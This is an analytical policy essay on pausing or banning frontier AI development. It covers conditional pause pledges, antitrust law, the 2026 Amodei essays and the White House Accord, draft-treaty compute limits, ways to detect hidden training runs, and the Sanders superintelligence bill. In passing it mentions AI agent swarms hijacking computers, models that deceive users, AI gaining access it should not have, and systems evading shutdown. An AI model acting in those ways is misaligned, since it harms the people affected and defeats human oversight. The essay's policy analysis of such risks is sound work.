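Favaro and Clark add that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. The terms would have to cover what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

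The wording leaves Anthropic a lot of room. Expecting to do something is weaker than promising to do it, and Anthropic could meet the pledge by slowing down slightly. The pledge also doesn't oblige Anthropic to act if all its American rivals stopped but one Chinese developer near the frontier did not.

A conditional pledge requires nothing of a company until others meet the conditions, so it is easy to make, and a company that never intended to stop could make the same pledge and keep training. Outsiders can best judge whether a company is sincere by what it does to bring the conditions about. The Anthropic Institute said it would do research and help build the verification systems. If a company spends little on that work while citing the lack of verification as its reason to continue, its pledge has failed.

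Some critics immediately dismissed Anthropic's pledge. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance" and said that Musk would never slow down. The article also reported that the call for a pause came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Sceptics suspected that the company was drawing regulators' attention to frontier AI as a business strategy while still racing to develop it. The timing is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't establish it, since a company that was truly worried would also have had reason to speak before taking on many more investors.

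Favaro and Clark had good reason to insist on verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed and ratified it, then greatly expanded a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people. Other governments had suspicions but no agreed way to check them, and Moscow did not admit the violation until 1992. Until then, the states that kept their word were at a disadvantage without knowing it. Favaro and Clark think AI would be even harder to police, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and whoever continues in secret could take the lead.

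### Agreements among rival companies

If several companies agreed to slow down together, none would have to fall behind the others. They would lose some revenue, but much of the harm would fall on customers, who would wait longer for better models, and on smaller companies that had hoped to catch up. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements between competitors.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are the standard example. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause would be an agreement of this kind, since rivals would be promising one another not to develop or release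 products.

The danger depends on the design. Felstead compares several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a failed safety test leads developers to pause:

| Version | How the pause comes about | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have agreed on nothing |
| Common auditor | Each company contracts separately with one auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still halts another's output |
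| Formal agreement | The companies commit to one another to pause | High, because a court may condemn the agreement per se |

Commitments, duties to notify one another, verification and consequences for cheating all make a pause more likely to hold. A prosecutor would also use them to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A company that wants a reliable pause must therefore take on more legal risk than one that accepts vague assurances.

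The companies could reply that they were protecting the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger public safety. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies.

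Antitrust law probably deters companies from agreeing to pause, even if they would win in court. A defendant could spend years in litigation and face triple damages, class actions and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials don't. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and they could use it to explain when a pause would be judged under the more lenient rule of reason. Congress could remove most of the problem by requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy, but the pause would then no longer be voluntary. An exemption or clear guidance would keep it voluntary, but Felstead warns that either would have to be narrow, or companies could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

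An agreement among companies to slow development can fail in court, or it can fail before the companies even discuss it because their lawyers advise against it. In the second case, outsiders would see several companies that say they favor a slowdown but don't slow down, and couldn't tell from that whether the companies were sincere.

### The autumn of 2026

The best test so far of what developers will do by choice began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason for slowing down was that, since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet,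 a network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes host government supervisors in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
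3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, describes Anthropic's commitment as the first time a lab had committed to unilateral measures, but calls the measures modest. Giving evaluators office badges does not by itself slow anything down, but it makes it possible to check a later promise to slow down.

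Altman gave the strongest support. He agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier development, offered evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and told employees that the company was considering slowing development. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he did not commit his company to anything. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, so the two are not simply rivals. Hassabis had already said in Davos that he would favor a pause if everyone joined. Stephanie Chan, who signed the employees' statement in July, counted him among the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down, though that is only support for having the option.

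David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that the companies were already free to slow down. Each company can do so alone, and his point is a fair challenge to executives who ask for a slowdown while continuing their own training runs. But a company that slows alone may fall behind its competitors, and companies that slow together may end up in court, so they are less free than Sacks implied. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya suspected that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. This is the standard worry about agreements between leading firms, and it would apply even if Amodei's fears were sincere.

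David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, objected to leaving the industry to regulate itself. His objection is serious because a company that invites evaluators in can later narrow their access or ignore their findings, and at worst it loses some of its reputation.

The White House preferred self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it also covered protections against AI systems gaining access they should not have, and that Trump backed building data centres quickly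 at the same event. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Nothing in these terms slows AI development, but the Accord does now have deadlines. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Hiring an auditor is a better commitment than a general promise to be careful because outsiders can check whether a company has done it, but it is also much easier to keep than a promise to train less.

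In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei finally announced some slowing. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had forced the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary.

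*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes other steps the company took. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. It also adopted the 14-day wait on using new models for AI research. Amodei proposed that Congress require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, as part of a law whose other principles include risk assessments and audits.

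Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait delays it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By this estimate, even his proposed law would add only about a third of a year.

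The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Dario Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. He later corrected the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) and repeated that the driver needs to stop the car. The comparison assumes that a cliff is close and that slowing down will not help the driver see it. Amodei rejects the second assumption because he thinks researchers can learn from current models how to make later ones safe.

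Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because its benefits are great and because he believes it can be built safely. The first reason would no longer apply if China verifiably stopped too, but the other two would count against any pause, including the one Anthropic had said in June that it would expect to join. Six days after making this argument, he allowed that a global pause including China was worth trying for. In January, according to Puel, he had thought it fundamentally impossible to slow AI down at all. A government deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's conditional pledge would have to guess which of these positions would prevail when its conditions were met.

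Meanwhile, the industry released models quickly. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, and in September it delayed the launch. By mid-November it had released both Astra and an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. On 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's latest advance to self-improvement, the process Amodei wanted to limit.

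In the eleven weeks after the heads of three rival companies endorsed a slowdown, one of the companies postponed a training run by six weeks and another temporarily held back a launch. Nobody stopped, and the frontier did not visibly slow. The delayed training run could still affect models due in 2027, and releases in October and November partly reflect work done before September. But the companies had not agreed to slow down together, and Google's pace suggests that Anthropic's example had not spread.

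### What slowing costs the company that does it

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies. A delay of that length would halve a three-month lead, or put a company that was level with its rivals six weeks behind.

One can put a rough size on such a gap. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. Suppose that a developer starts level with its rivals and then makes no progress at all while they continue at that rate:

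| Length of standstill | How much longer the rivals' tasks become |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% |
| 6 weeks | 27% |
| 6 months | 2.8 times as long |
| 1 year | 8 times as long |

Anthropic's actual delay should set it back by less than the 27%, because its research continues while pretraining waits. Customers might not notice a difference of that size, but they would notice an eightfold one, and a company that stopped for a year would probably lose most of those who use AI for difficult work. At roughly that point, a company that meant only to use up its lead would in effect have dropped out of the race.

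Lost sales are harder to estimate. A company that postpones a new model can keep selling the old one, so at first it loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought. The loss grows as rivals release better models and customers switch. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Its shares, which had just begun trading at $83, rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning of the announcement, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. Investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter, or valued the company's reputation for safety. The reaction weakens the claim that a public company cannot afford even a small delay, but it is weak evidence of how investors would react to a stop with no end date.

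Anthropic also gave up work on better models when it moved more than 100 people, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety. It gets something in return, since safer models are easier to sell and less likely to cause an expensive accident. Its competitors may benefit too, because they can use any safety methods Anthropic publishes without slowing down themselves.

The public's gain from one company's delay depends on who moves ahead in the meantime. If less careful companies overtake it, they will build the most powerful models, and Favaro and Clark warn that this could leave everyone less safe. The warning applies less when the delay is short or the rivals are just as careful. Every developer that thinks it is the most careful can also use the warning as an excuse to continue.

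A joint slowdown would avoid most of these losses, because no participant would fall behind another. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. The United States would keep its lead only if the slowdown were shorter than that lead or China slowed down too. American companies could protect their commercial advantage by agreeing among themselves to slow down, if the law allowed it, but they have no way to make a Chinese developer join them or to find out whether it has slowed down.

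## Defining forbidden AI development and detecting it

A government that bans AI development would need to define the forbidden activity in terms officials can apply before any harm occurs. It would also need ways to detect violations at home and abroad.

### Outcomes, capabilities and precursors

Some proposals would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* objects that a rule defined by a catastrophe takes effect only after the catastrophe, when nobody is left to enforce it. Laws usually apply before the harm occurs. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has stolen any data, and American export law punishes the unlicensed supply of restricted software whatever the supplier intended.

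The objection is a little too strong, since a court could apply the words "could lead to extinction" before any extinction happened. But the court would have to rule on a disputed forecast, and the developer would bring its own experts. The lawyer accepts vague terms in ordinary criminal law, where a court that mistakes manslaughter for murder does limited damage. Companies would exploit vague terms in an AGI ban, much as multinationals avoid tax while staying just inside the law.

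Nuclear agreements rely on quantities instead. The thresholds the lawyer lists include 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, the lawyer would prefer thresholds based on capabilities, such as whether a system can copy itself without help, acquire resources at scale, or systematically deceive people. Such a rule would target the capabilities people fear without restricting harmless systems.

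However, nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it, so a capability test usually comes after the dangerous system exists. Ordering the developer to delete it may not help. In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors a halt, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

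Officials can estimate training compute before a run starts, and they can count the chips and measure the electricity a large run needs. The lawyer considers compute caps a blunt substitute that companies would learn to get around. Compute is a poor measure of danger because some models become more capable by working longer on each answer, which a cap on training does not limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may be risky, and they are easier to defend in that role. Officials can use the threshold to choose which projects to examine, then use tests to help decide what to do about each one.

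### The limits in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. It is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it also counts any unauthorised development beyond its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so enforcers would only have to prove that a developer broke the limits.

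The limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training:

- Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP is forbidden.
- Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP is forbidden.
- Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

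Applied to some ordinary activities, these rules give the following results:

| Activity | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Asking an existing chatbot for help | Allowed, though its data centre is monitored |
| Training a small model on a home computer | Allowed without any report |
| Running three eight-chip H100 servers in a university building | Allowed, but the university must declare them |
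| Training a mid-sized model with 10²³ FLOP | Allowed only with approval |
| Training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese chatbot model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training large models for self-driving cars or medicine | Forbidden above 10²⁴ FLOP unless officials grant an exception |

The ban therefore covers models far less capable than superintelligence. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit of 10²⁴ training operations. People could keep using them, but companies could not train new ones that large. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Their caution is understandable, but someone who supports a "ban on superintelligence" might not expect it to forbid ordinary new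 chatbots.

The treaty also assumes that companies can safely keep running existing models, because in August 2025 its drafters thought these models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If Amodei is right that AI has since begun to accelerate its own development, that assumption no longer holds, and inspectors would have to check what people use existing models for as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Checking use is much harder, because a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run.

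### Ways of detecting violations

AI chips are easiest to track where companies make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. Inspectors at a small number of plants could count nearly every new chip, and sales records would show where most older ones went. Governments already have experience controlling chip exports, and such tracking affects few people outside the industry.

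Smuggling leaves a gap in those records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips had reached China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price, $3 billion would buy nearly 100,000 H100s. China is also developing its own chip industry, and foreign inspectors could enter its factories only with China's consent.

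To find the chips already in use, a government can make owners register them. The treaty would give owners 120 days to report the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the limit, and would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved them. A register contains only what owners declare, but officials can compare it with sales records and investigate any chips missing from it. Mandatory registration is a familiar legal technique, though in August 2026 Barnett was still urging governments to start identifying stockpiles. Registration would mean paperwork for a large company, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored data centre and use it remotely.

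Electricity use reveals large sites. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, while 16 need only 11 kilowatts. A large site also needs substations and transmission lines, and it emits heat that satellites can detect. Satellite monitoring is a mature technology and the least intrusive method, because nobody has to enter the country. But satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, and the power a few hundred chips need is easy to overlook.

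On-site inspectors can learn much more. They can count chips, examine records and question employees. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* points out that inspectors already do similar work at banks and nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. AI inspection is less developed. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit evaluators, but those evaluators work by invitation, and no rival states have tried inspecting each other's AI data centres.

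Inspection is also very intrusive, because inspectors may come across trade or military secrets. The treaty would give them access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. However, its governing council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own site. A refusal would arouse suspicion but would not reveal what was there.

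Checks built into the chips could reduce the need for inspectors. A chip could report its location, show whether it was being used for training, or shut down on command from the coalition. Connecting chips with slow cables would be a cruder way to hinder training, which with 2025 methods requires much faster links than running a finished model does. These checks could be less intrusive than inspectors if each chip reported only a few facts, though an off switch would give foreign officials power over a country's computers.

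The monitoring hardware is not ready. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that monitoring mechanisms had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and withstand attacks by states. As a co-author of the treaty, he has little reason to understate what the mechanisms can do. In 2025, he and his co-authors expected mechanisms strong enough for use between rival states to take another two to five years to develop, plus time to make new chips or refit old ones. Until then, inspectors would need physical access to the chips, or the owners would have to turn them off.

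Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers can uncover a project's purpose, even when the project is small or hidden inside a military base. The treaty would void non-disclosure agreements that stop employees from reporting violations and offer whistleblowers asylum. Spying is an old practice, but nobody has tested these whistleblower protections against a state determined to build superintelligence. The Soviet biological weapons program, which stayed secret for years despite its size, is a discouraging precedent. Spying also intrudes on people without their consent, and interviews put pressure on researchers who may have done nothing wrong.

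The size of a site largely determines which of these methods can find it. Scher and colleagues estimated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the treaty's limits, and which methods would help other countries find them:

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Usefulness of methods for finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections and whistleblowers all very useful |
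| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | The same |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Satellites only somewhat useful; sales records, inspections and whistleblowers still very useful |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Satellites no longer useful; sales records, inspections and whistleblowers still very useful |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Sales records and whistleblowers very useful; inspections only somewhat |

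These ratings are the drafters' judgments, not results from field trials. They show why the treaty sets the threshold at 16 chips, since a smaller cluster would take more than two years to complete a forbidden run. They also show why the threshold would be hard to enforce, as the drafters admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

A violator could try to buy chips through unrecorded sales, spread them over several sites or disguise the work. Spreading them out makes each site harder to find, but it usually slows training and requires more people to keep the secret. Detection methods are therefore more reliable together than separately. A project that satellites miss may still show up in sales records, or an employee may report it.

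### Why research is harder to restrict than chips

A cap on compute would not stop progress by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

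Chips are expensive physical objects made in a few factories, and large numbers of them need a great deal of power. But a few people with ordinary computers may be able to develop a new training method, and anyone who learns it can pass it on. A government can disconnect a hidden cluster if it finds one, but it can't retract a published idea. Better methods can also arrive suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of typical progress.

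It is also hard to decide which ideas to forbid. Carlsmith notes that restraint on AI development is harder to design when it must allow the alignment research it is meant to make time for. That research may require capable models, and its findings about how they work could help someone build better ones. American law has a precedent for forbidding ideas. Since 1946, it has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could rule.

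The small number of leading researchers makes forbidden research easier to detect. The treaty's drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview them and keep track of where they work. They could also check monitored training runs against the list of approved techniques, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Most researchers also want legal jobs and the respect of their colleagues, so a ban would discourage many of them even if officials rarely caught anyone.

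But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. A state that won't let inspectors into its military data centres probably won't let them question its classified researchers either. And if AI systems can do the research themselves, as frontier companies intend, tracking human researchers will achieve much less.

### How long a hidden site would need

Suppose that a secret site has 1% of the compute a frontier developer uses today, and that the compute needed for any given capability falls threefold each year. The site can match today's frontier once the requirement has fallen a hundredfold. If that takes *t* years, then

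3ᵗ = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

This assumes that the site adds no chips and that its operators learn of every improvement, and it leaves out the time the training run itself takes.

A common estimate is a threefold fall each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several measures of efficiency, and most are close to that rate. A more recent estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, the site needs only two years.

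The same formula shows how quickly the treaty's 16-chip limit would become outdated. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling, a cluster that was safely small becomes large enough to matter. The last column shows when a single H100 could do what 16 can do today:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 1% site matches today's frontier | One H100 does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
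| Twofold | 6.6 years | 4.0 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Tenfold | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| Fiftyfold | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, which would let the hidden site catch up in about 13 months. It measures how quickly later developers can match a known capability with less compute, which is what the site would be trying to do. But the estimate depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability, so it serves better as a warning than as a central estimate.

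The price of AI, which is also falling fast, is the wrong figure to use here. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, and part from competition between chatbot companies, which does not help a hidden site. Companies can also spend more compute on training a small model so that it costs less to run.

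*The Price of Progress* (2025) separates these effects by looking at open-weight models, which face stronger competition because anyone can run them, and then removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining fall in price is an estimate of the effect of better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports such an estimate for running models, about 3.2 times a year, compared with raw price falls of 9 to 900 times.

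A small site might also improve more slowly than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the largest gains depend on scale. Epoch AI notes that in one of the paper's comparisons, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The site would therefore gain less than a frontier developer from the same idea. But it could train its model on the output of a stronger existing one, which can save a lot of compute. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so planners can't safely assume they would have the full 4.2 years.

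### How far monitoring would have to spread

As compute needs fall, forbidden projects become smaller as well as cheaper. A model that needs 10,000 chips today would need 100 in 4.2 years if compute needs fall threefold a year, or in two years if they fall tenfold a year. Satellites can probably find a site with 10,000 chips but not one with 100. Officials would have to rely more on sales records, inspections and informants, which means watching more people more closely.

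The legal limits would have to fall too. To be as strict now as when its drafters proposed it a year ago, the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would have to be about 3 × 10²³ if algorithms improve threefold a year, or 10²³ if they improve tenfold. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower its compute limit as algorithms improve, and the treaty has a similar provision. Each reduction would bring more universities, small companies and eventually individuals under supervision. If progress continued for long enough, officials would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

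That is their main reason for restricting research. If the restrictions slowed the yearly fall in compute needs from threefold to 1.5-fold, the hidden site would need about 11 years instead of 4.2. The restrictions could therefore delay the site by years even if some forbidden research continued, but they would have to apply to secret state laboratories as well as universities and companies.

Growth in the number of chips creates a separate problem. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even without new discoveries, a country that joined a pause but kept buying chips could later break out of it faster. This is partly why the treaty would allow limits on chip production.

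Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Both stop advancing AI, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. The trailing country would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it cheated at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so it would need more monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

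The exact months depend on invented values for what each country gains and loses, so they are not forecasts. But the model gives planners a reason to make monitoring cheaper before a pause begins and to limit chip production during it. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, which is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example.

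## Enforcing a ban on companies and on states that refuse

When inspectors find a forbidden training run, someone has to stop it and discourage the next one. A government can send police to one of its own companies, but to stop another government it can only offer benefits, withhold supplies, or sabotage or attack the project.

### Penalties for companies

Licensing lets officials act earliest. If a company needs a licence to train large models, officials can refuse the licence before the company has spent much money or built anything dangerous. They can also revoke the licence of a company that breaks lesser rules.

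Fines come after the violation, and a company may treat them as a cost of doing business. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI, but even that might not deter a company that expected to build AGI first. Suppose a forbidden model is worth $200 billion to its developer. If officials have a 50% chance of catching the developer but let it keep the model, the fine has to exceed $400 billion before the developer expects to lose money. If they also confiscate the model, the fine has to exceed $200 billion. With a 90% chance of detection, these thresholds fall to about $222 billion without confiscation and $22 billion with it.

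Few companies could pay even the smallest of these sums, and shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A ban therefore needs penalties for individuals too. Prison is a serious threat to engineers, who would get only a small share of the profits from a forbidden model. Since few people can train a frontier model, deterring some of them could end a project even if its owners were willing to take the risk. But a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the law has to define the crime clearly.

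### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that many.

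The bill's definition of superintelligence changed during September. An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, extended the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have included AGI. The later wording covers only systems that exceed human performance. No existing test could reliably distinguish a system that equals people at most tasks from one that slightly surpasses them. A cautious company would therefore have to stop short of both, so the bill comes close to banning AGI despite its title.

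The ban applies to any "person or entity", so it would bind a lone researcher as well as Google. It would not directly stop a Chinese company working in China. To stop such companies, the sponsors rely on export controls and international agreements, which the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would pursue with the State Department.

At home, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Officials would monitor frontier systems for as long as they exist and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown. If a company built a superintelligence anyway, officials would supervise its destruction.

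Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes the last as a warning sign for officials, which is much less strict than a ban. The difference matters because models already on sale sometimes lie to their users, as Scher and colleagues note, so a law that made systems illegal for deception alone might ban current chatbots.

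Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business.

A government may hesitate to use a penalty as severe as dissolution. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal. About 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Prosecutors then became more willing to settle with large companies. Dissolving an AI company would also leave behind its chips and models, which creditors would normally sell, possibly to a competitor. The department's power to supervise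 their destruction may therefore matter more than the dissolution itself.

The pause would begin at once and last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend heavily on the president, who could prolong it by leaving posts empty or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

The bill's sponsors argue in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, that the law would hold companies to promises they had already made. OpenAI, for example, had said that it would "halt further development" if its technology outgrew the company's ability to operate it safely. A few people in the industry support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, both quoted by Cappelletti (2026)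 in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. It had no number when the sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti thinks it has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In March 2026, Sanders had already tried to halt construction of new data centres with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that went to the Commerce Committee.

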